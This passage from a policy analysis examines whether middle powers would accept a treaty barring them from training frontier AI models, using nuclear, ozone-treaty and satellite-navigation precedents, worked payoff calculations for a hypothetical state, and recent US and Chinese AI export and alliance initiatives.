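The NPT's restricted states kept the right to make reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most reactors need, and reprocessing recovers plutonium from used fuel. Both processes can also supply material for a bomb. In 2009 the UAE promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel. This was the first time an American partner had accepted such an obligation in a nuclear cooperation agreement, according to the official papers in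 the U.S. Congress's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009).

The UAE announced in a 2008 policy paper that it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing and rely on long-term foreign supplies of nuclear fuel. It signed an agreement with the United States in January 2009, but the two governments then reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban on both activities. President Obama told Congress that the new article would turn the UAE's policy into a legal obligation. The equivalent in AI would be a country that had already chosen to be only a deployer committing to that status by treaty. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

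The UAE got a working nuclear industry. Its four reactors now supply 25% of its electricity, according to Mint's *Donald Trump's Saudi deal risks nuclear proliferation*. A South Korean company won the contract to build them ten days after the UAE's agreement with the United States took effect. The agreement still mattered because the Korean design used American technology that needed export approval.

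The US promise to supply fuel was weaker than the UAE's promise not to make its own. The United States agreed only to "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply while the agreement lasted. The agreement runs for 30 years, but the ban can outlast it, continuing for as long as any material or equipment subject to the agreement remains in the UAE and could still be useful for nuclear work. If the UAE enriched uranium, the United States could end cooperation and demand its equipment back, with compensation. The violations that trigger these rights do not include a failure to supply fuel.

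The UAE gets better protection from a competitive market. In 2012 it signed contracts with six suppliers of uranium and fuel services, including French, Russian and European companies, so no one government could easily cut it off. The ban also applies only on Emirati territory, so its wording would allow the UAE to own part of an enrichment plant in another country.

The UAE also obtained a clause confirming that its terms would be no less favourable than those the United States gave any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. If one of those states got a better agreement, the United States would give the UAE the details and, on request, consult about amending their 2009 agreement. The United States did not promise to amend the agreement, which can change only if both governments consent.

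Saudi Arabia has now negotiated better terms. The U.S. Department of Energy announced the deal in July in *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment. If both governments then agreed, Saudi Arabia could host a plant enriching uranium to as much as 5% uranium-235, or 20% after a further study, according to the Arms Control Association. The agreement also leaves out the Additional Protocol, a more intrusive inspection arrangement that the UAE had to adopt before receiving American nuclear exports.

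In early December 2026, a Senate vote on the Saudi agreement was still pending. The agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both chambers of Congress voted to stop it, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. There is no known report that the UAE has asked for consultations. If it does, Washington could argue that Saudi Arabia has so far received only a study of enrichment, although the lighter inspections already look like a better term. The UAE might also struggle to find out what Saudi Arabia was offered, because two side letters to the Saudi agreement are secret and the equal-terms clause lets Washington withhold details that US law or the Saudi agreement protects.

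Saudi Arabia started from a similar position to the UAE's. It signed a non-binding memorandum with the Bush administration in 2008 and initially said it would buy nuclear fuel abroad, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal*. By 2023 its energy minister wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle". Saudi Arabia kept the option of producing its own fuel and gained a path to doing so, but after more than a decade of talks it still has no power reactor, while the UAE has had nuclear electricity for years. A state that expects to need the technology soon could reasonably sign early and accept worse terms than one that can wait.

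South Korea also gained from persistence. Its agreement with the United States allowed enrichment below 20% if a joint commission approved, and in November 2025 Washington dropped its long-standing opposition to such enrichment. Exceptions like this create resentment elsewhere. After the Saudi announcement, a spokesman for Iran's interior ministry accused the United States of discriminating over who may have a nuclear programme (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026, *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*). For a middle power considering an AI treaty, the more practical worry is that the developer states might later make an exception for a rival that had refused to sign.

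### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The UAE relied mainly on commercial suppliers. Other proposals included a guaranteed fuel reserve to reassure states. In 2009 the Arms Control Association described a system, backed by the United States and others, in which only a few countries would enrich uranium. The rest would be assured a supply of fuel so that they had less reason to build their own plants.

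The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs nuclear inspections, has a version of the reserve. Its board approved a fuel bank in December 2010, Kazakhstan opened the storage site in 2017, and the agency finished stocking it in 2019. Donors contributed about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and $10 million from the UAE. A country can apply to buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it can't get fuel on the market. It must also have comprehensive IAEA safeguards and no unresolved questions about its compliance.

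Many developing countries distrusted the idea of a fuel bank because they suspected that suppliers would use a fuel guarantee to argue that nobody else needed to enrich. In 2006 six supplier states had proposed guarantees only for countries that chose not to develop enrichment, and met strong opposition. The IAEA bank therefore has no such condition, and customers keep their full legal right to enrich. When the IAEA board voted on the bank, 28 members voted in favour, none voted against and six abstained, including Argentina, South Africa and Brazil, which had its own enrichment plant.

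No country is known to have bought fuel from the fuel bank, but it is a last resort and the commercial market has kept working. A better test is whether it has discouraged enrichment, and there is little evidence that it has. Saudi Arabia and South Korea have both sought enrichment since it opened, and no government is known to have dropped plans to enrich uranium because of it.

The bank's size may be one reason. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a typical 1-gigawatt reactor for about three years. The UAE's four reactors have a combined capacity of about 5.6 gigawatts, so the whole reserve would last them:

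3 ÷ 5.6 ≈ 0.54 years

Six months might be long enough to find another supplier after a commercial dispute, but not to outlast a long political one. Fuel security is also only one motive for enriching uranium. A reserve in Kazakhstan doesn't give a government an export industry or the ability to build a bomb later.

### The Montreal Protocol's developing-country class

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also has two classes, but it favours the poorer one. The protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A developing country could delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kg of the original controlled substances per person each year, weighted by the damage they do. If its use rose above that limit before 1999, it lost the extra time.

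China and India did not sign in 1987. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and both governments objected to paying for expensive substitutes so that others' mistakes could be corrected. They also had considerable leverage. Together they had about 2 billion people, so at the 0.3 kg limit they could have used:

2 billion × 0.3 kg = 600,000 tonnes a year

The world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. China and India were using far less than their limit, but if their consumption had grown towards it, they could have undone much of the benefit of cuts elsewhere.

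In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund that would pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising by up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out billions of dollars. Money was not the only inducement, because countries that stayed outside the protocol faced restrictions on trade in the controlled chemicals.

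The developing countries got funding and a say in how it is spent. They hold half of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority of both the developing and the developed members. The amended protocol states that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving finance and technology. A country that can't meet its obligations because this help has fallen short may notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do. In the meantime, they can't use the non-compliance procedure against it. The UAE has no comparable protection if its promised fuel doesn't arrive.

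The two classes were also moving towards the same rule. Rich countries had to end nearly all production and use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. No country kept a permanent right to make CFCs for the others. Developing countries got more time because they had less money and less responsibility for the problem, so they had no reason to resent their status as a sign of inferiority.

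This makes the protocol a poor precedent for deployer-only status, though diplomats often cite it as a model of a successful treaty. An AI agreement with the same structure would restrict American and Chinese developers first and give India or Saudi Arabia another decade to train large models. That structure would suit a plan for an eventual global limit much better than one to reserve frontier training for two countries.

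### Galileo

European governments have refused to rely on a foreign technology even when it was free. The United States offered the civilian GPS signal free to the whole world, but the American military ran the system and deliberately made that signal less accurate until May 2000. European leaders worried that the military could degrade the signal again, or deny it, in a crisis.

In March 2002 the US State Department said it saw "no compelling need" for Galileo, Europe's proposed alternative to GPS, arguing that GPS would meet users' needs for the foreseeable future. The French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned a few months earlier that without Galileo, Europe would become a technological vassal. European transport ministers approved the project later that March.

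American officials also objected on military grounds. One of the planned European signals would have overlapped with a new GPS signal for the armed forces, so the United States could not have jammed the European signal in a war without affecting its own. In 2004 the two sides agreed to move the European signal and make the civilian services of both systems compatible. Europe kept its own system but accepted a limit on its design, which may be a more realistic outcome for a middle power than either full independence or no independence.

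Galileo began offering services in December 2016, years late and at a cost of around €10 billion, roughly three times the early estimate. Most phones now use it together with GPS, and when Galileo failed for six days in July 2019, its users automatically fell back on GPS. Europe therefore gained a second system while keeping access to the first. Under a treaty that exchanged the right to build for a promise of access, it would have had only GPS.

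Shared ownership did not guarantee continued access. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the European Union. The government set aside £92 million to study building its own system, then abandoned the plan in 2020. The case supports the claim that governments will pay heavily for independence from a friendly supplier, but it also shows that one of them gave up when the price was too high.

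### Applying these cases to frontier AI

The NPT asked most states to give up something with no civilian use that mattered to them. A frontier model is a civilian product, and a treaty would have to separate the right to use it from the right to make it. The UAE's promise is a closer parallel, but enriched uranium is easier to replace than access to a frontier model. Fuel from France does the same job as fuel from Russia, and a reactor can run for more than a year on the fuel already inside it. Only two countries train frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that their governments can withdraw access "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances".

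In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, an essay in a Pakistani newspaper, Zeeshan Ahmad (2026) makes a harsher comparison. Ahmad argues that the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civil nuclear technology leased expertise rather than sharing it, and that American AI exports do the same. The essay cites Pakistan's experience of sanctions. But Washington imposed those sanctions over Pakistan's weapons programme, and Pakistan had some idea of what would trigger them. Foreign users of Anthropic's models lost access in June 2026 without having broken any rule, so in that respect the AI case was worse.

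Under the NPT, restricted states benefited from their neighbours' restraint, but that benefit might not carry over to a deployer-only treaty either. A neighbour without nuclear weapons can't launch a nuclear attack. But a deployer-only treaty would let Norland's neighbour use frontier models, including for cyber attacks if the developer's safeguards failed. The neighbour's promise not to train a model would protect Norland only against dangers that come from training itself or from having more developers, such as a new model escaping its makers' control. Governments disagree about how serious those dangers are, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons was well known by 1968.

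It is also harder to say what an AI treaty should ban. Uranium has no sharp natural boundary between fuel and weapons, as the table shows. The table uses the standard formula for enrichment work and assumes that the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste.

| Uranium-235 | Typical use | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 0% |
| 5% | Power reactors | 67% |
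| 20% | Some research reactors | 89% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done two-thirds of the work for a bomb. Governments can still write a 5% enrichment limit into an agreement, because inspectors can measure a sample and physicists agree on what the result means. Inspectors might also be able to verify how many operations a training run used, but they couldn't determine from that whether the model was dangerous. Belfield notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, which is why governments use compute as a proxy.

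Norland also couldn't know when it signed how much it was giving up, because what the AI limit allowed would change over time. Uranium enriched to 90% is as useful for a weapon now as it was in 1968, but a fixed compute threshold would allow more capable models each year, and the developer states might later want to lower it. Belfield says regulators intend their thresholds to rise over time so that they catch only a few frontier systems. In a deployer-only treaty, a threshold that rose like this would keep Norland behind the leaders.

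The parties to the Montreal Protocol have tightened its limits on chemicals it already covered as scientists learned more about the ozone layer, without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, they can bind every party by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all the parties, so the restricted states can block one if enough of them act together. It also needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states and of every other party on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. If an AI treaty copied the NPT's rule, a single developer state could block any rise in the threshold, but Norland could refuse to ratify a lower one. Under the Montreal Protocol's rule, a lower threshold would need the support of most deployers, but it would then bind Norland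 even if Norland had voted against it.

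## Access, money and security guarantees as inducements

States that accepted restrictions under earlier treaties were promised fuel, technology or money in return, and some of those promises proved weaker than the restrictions. A deployer-only treaty would have to offer a middle power enough to compensate for giving up the option to become a developer, and its government would have to believe that the offer would last.

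### The bargain in numbers

In the first version of the invented calculation above, Norland's option to develop a frontier model is worth 10 and costs 5 to keep, both in billions of dollars. If Norland gives up the option before spending the 5, it loses 5 net. Suppose the developer states promise a benefit worth 8 in return, such as access to their best models, and Norland gets nothing if they break the promise. If p is the chance that they keep it, signing pays only if:

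8p > 5, or p > 62.5%

A broken promise could also leave Norland worse off than no promise at all, because its ministries would have built their work around the foreign models and its own researchers would have left. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), warn that countries which planned around promised benefits could end up more dependent if a frontier state withdrew them. If a breach cost Norland an extra 3, the condition would become:

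8p − 3(1 − p) > 5, or p > 73%

An average chance can still mislead, because Norland needs its option in only 10% of cases. Suppose the promised benefit is worth 2 in ordinary times and 62 in a crisis, which averages out at 8. If the developer states always keep their promise in ordinary times but only 30% of the time in a crisis, they keep it 93% of the time overall. The promise is then worth:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 62 ≈ 3.7

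That is less than the 5 Norland gives up. For it to reach 5, the developer states would have to keep their word in more than half of all crises.

Developer states would be least likely to keep a promise of access during a crisis. In a wave of cyber attacks, for example, American agencies and companies would want the strongest models and the scarce chips for themselves. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important. The crisis might also be a dispute between Norland and a developer state. By then Norland would have little to threaten in return, since rebuilding its programme would take years. And if frontier models had given the developer state a decisive lead, it could break almost any promise without consequences.

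A government with a weak option would accept less in return for giving it up. In the version where chip suppliers often refuse to sell, Norland's option is worth only 4, and giving it up saves 1. Norland could save that 1 without signing anything, so the treaty would still have to offer it something. But even a doubtful promise might be worth more to Norland than a right it had stopped paying to use.

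| Norland's position | Net loss from giving up the option | Chance needed for a benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Option worth 10, the 5 already spent | 10 | Not enough even if certain |
| Option worth 10, nothing spent yet | 5 | 62.5% |
| Option worth 7, nothing spent yet | 2 | 25% |
| Option worth 4, nothing spent yet | None (saves 1) | Close to zero |

Developer states could save money by paying each government according to the strength of its option to develop frontier AI itself. But if governments expected this, they would have a reason to spend more on frontier programmes before the talks began.

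### What could be shared, and why

Dennis and colleagues identify three kinds of benefit a frontier state could share: the resources used to develop AI (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished models, and money. They also find three motives for sharing. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster, and others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate technology on their own terms. Frontier states may also share to win support for their foreign policy or for international safety rules.

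A deployer-only treaty would rest mainly on foreign policy and safety. Dennis and colleagues describe how states could offer benefits on condition that others join a safety agreement. They cite a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe for a modern version of Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear-sharing programme of the 1950s, in which members of an alliance would commit to developing AI safely and keeping high-risk models from non-members. If the promise of benefits were credible, a lagging state might gain more by cutting its own AI spending than by joining an uncertain race.

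A government that wants technological independence would value chips and training for its researchers most, but these would help it regain the ability to develop its own models, which a deployer-only treaty is meant to remove. The treaty would ban it from developing competing models, which Dennis and colleagues give as an example of a condition that could undermine a recipient's independence.

Inducements could also be coercive. A frontier state could impose new controls on a technology that other countries used to buy freely, then offer to relax them in return for a signature. The signatory would only regain access that it had before the talks started.

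### Guaranteed access to frontier models

Participants at the Stanford and Carnegie workshop in June 2026 discussed a bargain in which the United States would guarantee access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. According to Stanford FSI, the main obstacle is that many governments don't currently regard the United States as a credible long-term partner. Without trust, the guarantee matters less than the leverage each side has over the other. The bargain therefore looks most workable for countries with something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Even they could perhaps use that leverage only once, because suppliers would then look for alternatives. Many governments also worry more about jobs and dependence than about catastrophic AI risks, so they may see little benefit in the safety commitments.

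In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes framework agreements between governments and AI developers. Most countries now get foreign AI by downloading open-weight models, paying developers for use over the internet or buying consumer subscriptions. He considers none of these reliable enough for a whole economy to depend on. Under the agreements, a developer would promise the government specified capabilities and accept guarantees and conditions for its contracts with local companies. He thinks a technology deal between the United States and Britain came closest to this model, but it has stalled.

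Leicht distinguishes three risks for an importer and suggests a different protection for each.

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or a weaker product | A predatory software company | Systems that can switch between models |
| Less capacity than promised | The oil exporters' group OPEC | Inference from several places, including some at home |
| A complete cut-off | Russia's use of its exports | Secure domestic data centres and a fallback model |

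A contract could limit price rises and entitle Norland to the same model that American customers get. It would offer much less protection against a cut-off, because a contract with a company doesn't bind that company's government, as foreign customers found in June 2026.

A treaty could bind the government directly. The United States could promise not to use export controls against members, or promise a year's notice and let Norland resume training in the meantime. But American negotiators would almost certainly insist on a national security exception, and a president who believed a model was dangerous would not wait a year. Security concerns also prompted the June order, so the exception would probably cover the situation Norland fears most.

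Money could make the promise more credible. Suppose the developer states deposited 3 with a neutral institution, which would pay it to Norland after a breach. The condition for signing would become:

8p + 3(1 − p) > 5, or p > 40%

The payment would not restore access during an emergency. The parties would also have to agree on what counted as a breach, which would be difficult if a supplier kept the service running but made it slower or less capable.

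### Several suppliers and a smaller model in reserve

Leicht recommends that middle powers buy access from several sources, run some inference at home and keep a less capable model in reserve. Buying from several companies protects against one company's failures, but not against an order from the government that has authority over them all. Suppose each American company has a 10% chance of failing Norland for its own reasons, and Washington has a 5% chance of stopping them all. With one supplier, Norland's chance of losing access is:

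0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5%

With three suppliers, it is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

The risk would never fall below 5%, however many American suppliers Norland added. Adding a Chinese supplier with an independent 10% chance of failure would cut it to about 0.5%. Norland would have to weigh that protection against the security risks of relying on a Chinese supplier and the chance that Washington would object. Leicht prefers the United States as a partner but accepts that some middle powers will do well by playing the two exporters off against each other.

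A reserve model would matter most if access were cut off completely. Leicht suggests that European allies could share one developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback, though he does not expect it to reach the frontier. In his view, a government that spends a few hundred million dollars on a supposed frontier project may be in the most dangerous position, because it will keep waiting for results and put off negotiating for imports. It may also push its companies to use a worse product to keep the project alive. He would give national developers limited support and end it if following the frontier became too expensive.

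A fallback worth 3 after a breach would have the same effect on the bargain as the deposit, except that Norland would have to pay for it. If keeping the fallback cost 1, signing would pay only if:

8p + 3(1 − p) > 5 + 1, or p > 60%

That is barely better than the 62.5% needed without a fallback. If five countries shared the cost equally, each would pay 0.2 and the required chance would fall to 44%. This supports Leicht's idea of a joint fallback rather than a separate model for every country, provided the partners would still share it in a crisis.

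His strategy is compatible with deployer-only status only if the treaty lets deployers train fairly large models. Mistral's planned cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel could reach a limit of 10^26 operations in about three months.

### Chips and weights on the state's own soil

A government that doubts promises of remote access could ask for chips on its own territory. *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht's essay on deals between AI companies and governments, separates large projects, which supply enough chips for almost any purpose, from narrow ones for particular tasks. Stargate UAE is his example of a large project. Stargate UK, a smaller OpenAI project, may be an example of a narrow one, with the equivalent of 20,000 H100s earmarked for specific public-sector uses.

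Even a narrow project would create a problem for a deployer-only treaty, because many chips that run models can also train them. With the assumptions used for the example cluster, 20,000 H100s could perform the following number of operations in 100 days:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25

That is more than three times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The chips could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours, though matching Grok 4's training compute would take two years. A developer state that gave Norland chips as an inducement would want to check how they were used.

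Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' computing jobs to detect forbidden training. Chip controls like those Belfield describes could be stricter. Either method would also give outsiders some view of Norland's computing, or some power over it. The more the developer states could verify, the less Norland would gain from having the chips at home.

Leicht finds a similar conflict in commercial deals. A developer wants to make it hard for customers to switch to a rival, which it can do by contract or by supplying chips designed for its own models. Google is well placed to do this because it makes competitive AI chips. Governments want to be able to switch, and Leicht thinks developers without their own chips could appeal to buyers who care about this. But any such project still needs maintenance and a continuing supply of models, so he considers many "sovereign"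 data centres sovereign only compared with an ordinary subscription.

The treaty could go further and place a copy of a frontier model's weights in a data centre that Norland guarded. If Norland also controlled the chips, nobody could switch off that copy remotely. But a spy could steal the weights or a careless employee could leak them, and the developer could never recall them.

The copy would also age quickly. If open-weight models stayed about four months behind the frontier, a free download would soon match it for most purposes. Norland would therefore need regular updates and would depend on the supplier to keep sending them. A copy delivered before a crisis would still be useful during a short cut-off, and Norland could rely on it more than on a promise to send one later.

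### Money and a share of compute

Developer states could also pay Norland. One source of money is the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal by O'Keefe and others under which AI companies would commit in advance to giving away part of their profits above a very high threshold. Suppose a clause took 20% of a company's profits above 1% of world output, which would be roughly $1.2 trillion a year. A company that earned $1.5 trillion would owe:

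0.2 × (1.5 − 1.2) = $0.06 trillion, or $60 billion

If a fund divided this equally among the world's people, a country with 1% of them would receive $600 million. The rates are invented, but they show that a share of extreme profits could pay nothing for years and only a modest amount after that. No company earns close to the threshold today. One attraction for Norland is that the arrangement would pay most if AI became extremely valuable, which is when Norland would most regret giving up its option.

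Companies may not keep such promises once they become expensive. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns and planned to pass any excess to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Dennis and colleagues suggest making commitments legally binding from the start.

Governments could instead tax AI companies and spend the revenue abroad, perhaps through an international fund that also held shares in those companies. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target for rich countries of 0.7% of national income.

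The amount of money needed is another difficulty. In 2024, the United States launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with a pledge of $100 million to expand access and skills in developing countries. That would cover 2% of the $5 billion Norland would lose. If 20 middle powers each asked for $5 billion, the total would be $100 billion, twice what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

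Cash has an advantage over access because the developer states can't easily take it back. If they paid Norland $6 billion on signature, Norland would be better off whatever they did later. But they would have to trust Norland not to take the money and leave the treaty. Ten annual payments of $600 million would give both sides a reason to continue. If the payments stopped after three years, though, Norland would have received only $1.8 billion and might already have lost its engineers.

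Money would also appeal to some middle powers much more than others. Dennis and colleagues discuss money mainly as help for countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold, and India is the only one of the five below it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have more trouble getting permission to buy chips than finding the money for them.

A share of compute might suit those two better. Dennis and colleagues describe subsidies for cloud computing and pools of chips that several states could fund and use, as European governments pooled money for particle physics at CERN. They note that providers can increase, reduce or withdraw cloud access as needed. This makes cloud access easier to offer but gives Norland less reason to rely on it. A deployer-only treaty would probably restrict the shared chips to inference and small training runs, so Norland would gain capacity to use AI but not a cheaper way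 to develop it.

### Military and cyber protection

A developer state could offer to defend Norland against the dangers of AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing models with defensive cyber capabilities, because an attack on one country can spread to others. They compare this to the United States sharing satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions.

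This kind of promise may be more reliable than a promise of commercial access, because the developer state would also suffer if Norland's networks became a base for attacks. But shared interests are not a complete safeguard, as the June 2026 withdrawal also affected partner governments. A model that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so a developer state might restrict it just when it became most useful.

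Sharing the results would avoid part of this problem. An American agency could use a frontier model to find flaws in widely used software and send Norland the repairs. Norland could keep using the repairs it had received, even after a dispute. It would still depend on the agency to find new flaws, and it might not want to show a foreign government the code that runs its power stations.

The offer to a middle power could include military protection, such as defence of data centres or a promise to respond to attacks. Its value would depend on what protection the country already had. Japan has a security treaty with the United States, so repeating that guarantee in an AI agreement would add little. Threatening to withdraw the existing guarantee unless Japan signed would be pressure rather than an inducement. France, which has its own nuclear weapons, would also gain less than a country without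 them.

Protection would be more useful to the UAE and Saudi Arabia now, after the attacks of 2026, although a larger American presence could also make a site more of a target. An AI guarantee could be even harder to rely on than the nuclear guarantee India sought in the 1960s, because it may take weeks to work out who carried out a cyber attack, and allies could disagree about whether the attack was serious enough to require a response.

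### The American export programme

The United States already offers many of these benefits without asking for deployer-only status. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that will sell complete AI systems abroad. Each package includes hardware, data tools, models, security and applications for particular industries, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI since President Trump ordered the change.

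The groups were selected from 78 applications and have 19 lead companies in total, including Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. They get government help but no export contract. The department will list approved packages in a catalogue, give the companies priority in export licensing and help them find federal finance. A second route, due to open on 30 November, is for groups formed for a particular foreign deal, which need to supply only the parts the buyer wants. The department is also creating a main gateway for these exports, described in the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

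A buyer pays for the package and accepts American vetting and licence conditions. The US government aims for its companies to win customers who might otherwise choose Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. There is no known requirement that buyers give up training their own models. A country that buys the whole package may find its own programme harder to justify, but it keeps the legal right to restart that programme.

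The AI Exports Program may add less as an inducement than it seems to. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should treat it as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would make anyway. In his essay on export deals, Leicht recommends concentrating support on countries that companies find difficult or unprofitable to serve. He also warns that Washington's close involvement can put off buyers who want independence from it, especially when American officials say openly that they want the world to run on American AI.

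The Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions on the same day. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule requires licences for five more countries and greatly increases scrutiny of chip sales to data centres run by third parties abroad. It also formally revoked the Diffusion Rule. The department was therefore promising faster licences for some exports while creating new licence requirements for others. No offer to exempt Brazil in return for limits on training is known, but if the department later made one, Brazil would face the kind of coercion that Dennis and colleagues describe.

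### Pax Silica

The United States announced Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and other goods that AI depends on. On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration. The signatories included India, Japan and the UAE but not France or Saudi Arabia, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). The ten governments plan five working groups on subjects including AI adoption, supply chains and security.

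The declaration places more demands on members as security partners than as customers. Members aim to prevent theft, unauthorised transfers and hostile acquisitions of sensitive technology, and to protect ports, power systems and communications networks. The Free Press Journal's *India Enters 10-Nation AI Security Alliance Led By US* (2026) reports that members will also seek more varied suppliers, but gives no investment commitments or timetable. Published accounts mention no limit on the models that members may develop, and one working group will deal with pro-innovation policies.

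The State Department had already launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). This could benefit members, but Singapore's experience shows that membership gives little protection. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the Commerce Department put it on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies, so the department may grant most of the licences. Still, an Indian official could reasonably conclude that joining an American-led group doesn't guarantee a supply of chips.

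### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China first proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. The news site Arab48 also lists Brazil, Serbia and several others, and counts ten members from Africa and twelve from Asia. None of the five middle powers examined here is among the founders these reports name.

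The organisation offers members a place in a forum that the United States does not lead. China also promised in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative to support AI infrastructure and access to AI products in poorer countries. But public descriptions of the new organisation set out its aims without specifying quantities of compute or guaranteeing access to particular models. They also do not mention any duty to buy Chinese technology or any limit on training.

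A country can combine these arrangements with others. Indonesia and Brazil helped found China's organisation and can still apply for licences to buy American chips. There is no good evidence that the new licence requirement was a punishment for joining, since Singapore signed with Washington and faces the same requirement.

| Arrangement | What it offers | What it asks in return | Reported limit on developing models |
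|---|---|---|---|
| US export programme | Complete AI systems, faster licensing, help with finance | Payment, vetting, licence conditions | None |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on supplies, adoption and security | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | A forum, with cooperation and shared benefits as aims | Support for its general principles | None |

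These arrangements give states less reason to accept a deployer-only treaty. Norland can buy an American system or join a group led by either superpower and still keep the right to develop a frontier model. If it could already get 3 of the promised 8 this way, the treaty would add only 5, which would match what Norland gave up only if the developer states were certain to keep their promise.

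## Shared ownership, limits on developers and exit clauses as inducements

Promises of access, chips or money would compensate middle powers for accepting deployer-only status but would leave them below countries that develop frontier models. Negotiators could instead reduce this inequality by letting middle powers own part of a frontier developer, limiting training in the United States and China as well, or specifying how the restriction could end.

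### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint developer for what it calls "AI bridge powers", countries that have talent, data and compute but can't sustain frontier development alone. Its 29 authors include several people from an Oxford University institute, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former Indian government scientific adviser K. VijayRaghavan.

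The argument for pooling training is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can split the cost. Inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, so countries gain little by sharing them. Members would therefore train the model together, and each could run it on its own chips.

The group projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. If ten members split the cost of one such run and one such cluster equally, each would pay about $2.7 billion. A real programme would cost more because it also needs experiments. If the final run used the same share of research compute as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, a programme with a $6.6 billion run would spend roughly $29–69 billion on research compute in total.

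Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned computers could support a frontier model within a few years. By their count, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. All 79,000 would need about six months to match Grok 4's training run. The European Union's five planned "gigafactories", with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, would add considerably to this capacity. But Abecassis and colleagues concede in a footnote that this depends on continued access to hardware sold mostly by American companies.

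Member governments would oversee the project, but appointed managers would run it without seeking consensus on every decision. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or researchers, and their rights to the models might grow with their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license the model to members, offer it through a central service or publish it for everyone. With the weights on its own chips, Norland could keep running the model after a quarrel with its partners, but a central service would leave it dependent on whichever country hosted the servers.

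The blueprint doesn't ask members to give up training models at home. To turn it into an inducement, negotiators would have to add a term under which each member ended its own frontier programme in return for the treaty recognising the partnership as a developer. Washington and Beijing would then face one new competitor instead of ten possible ones, but it would be much stronger than most of the ten.

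### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht gives a much higher price for a joint project, about $500 billion over four years. His separate estimates support the total:

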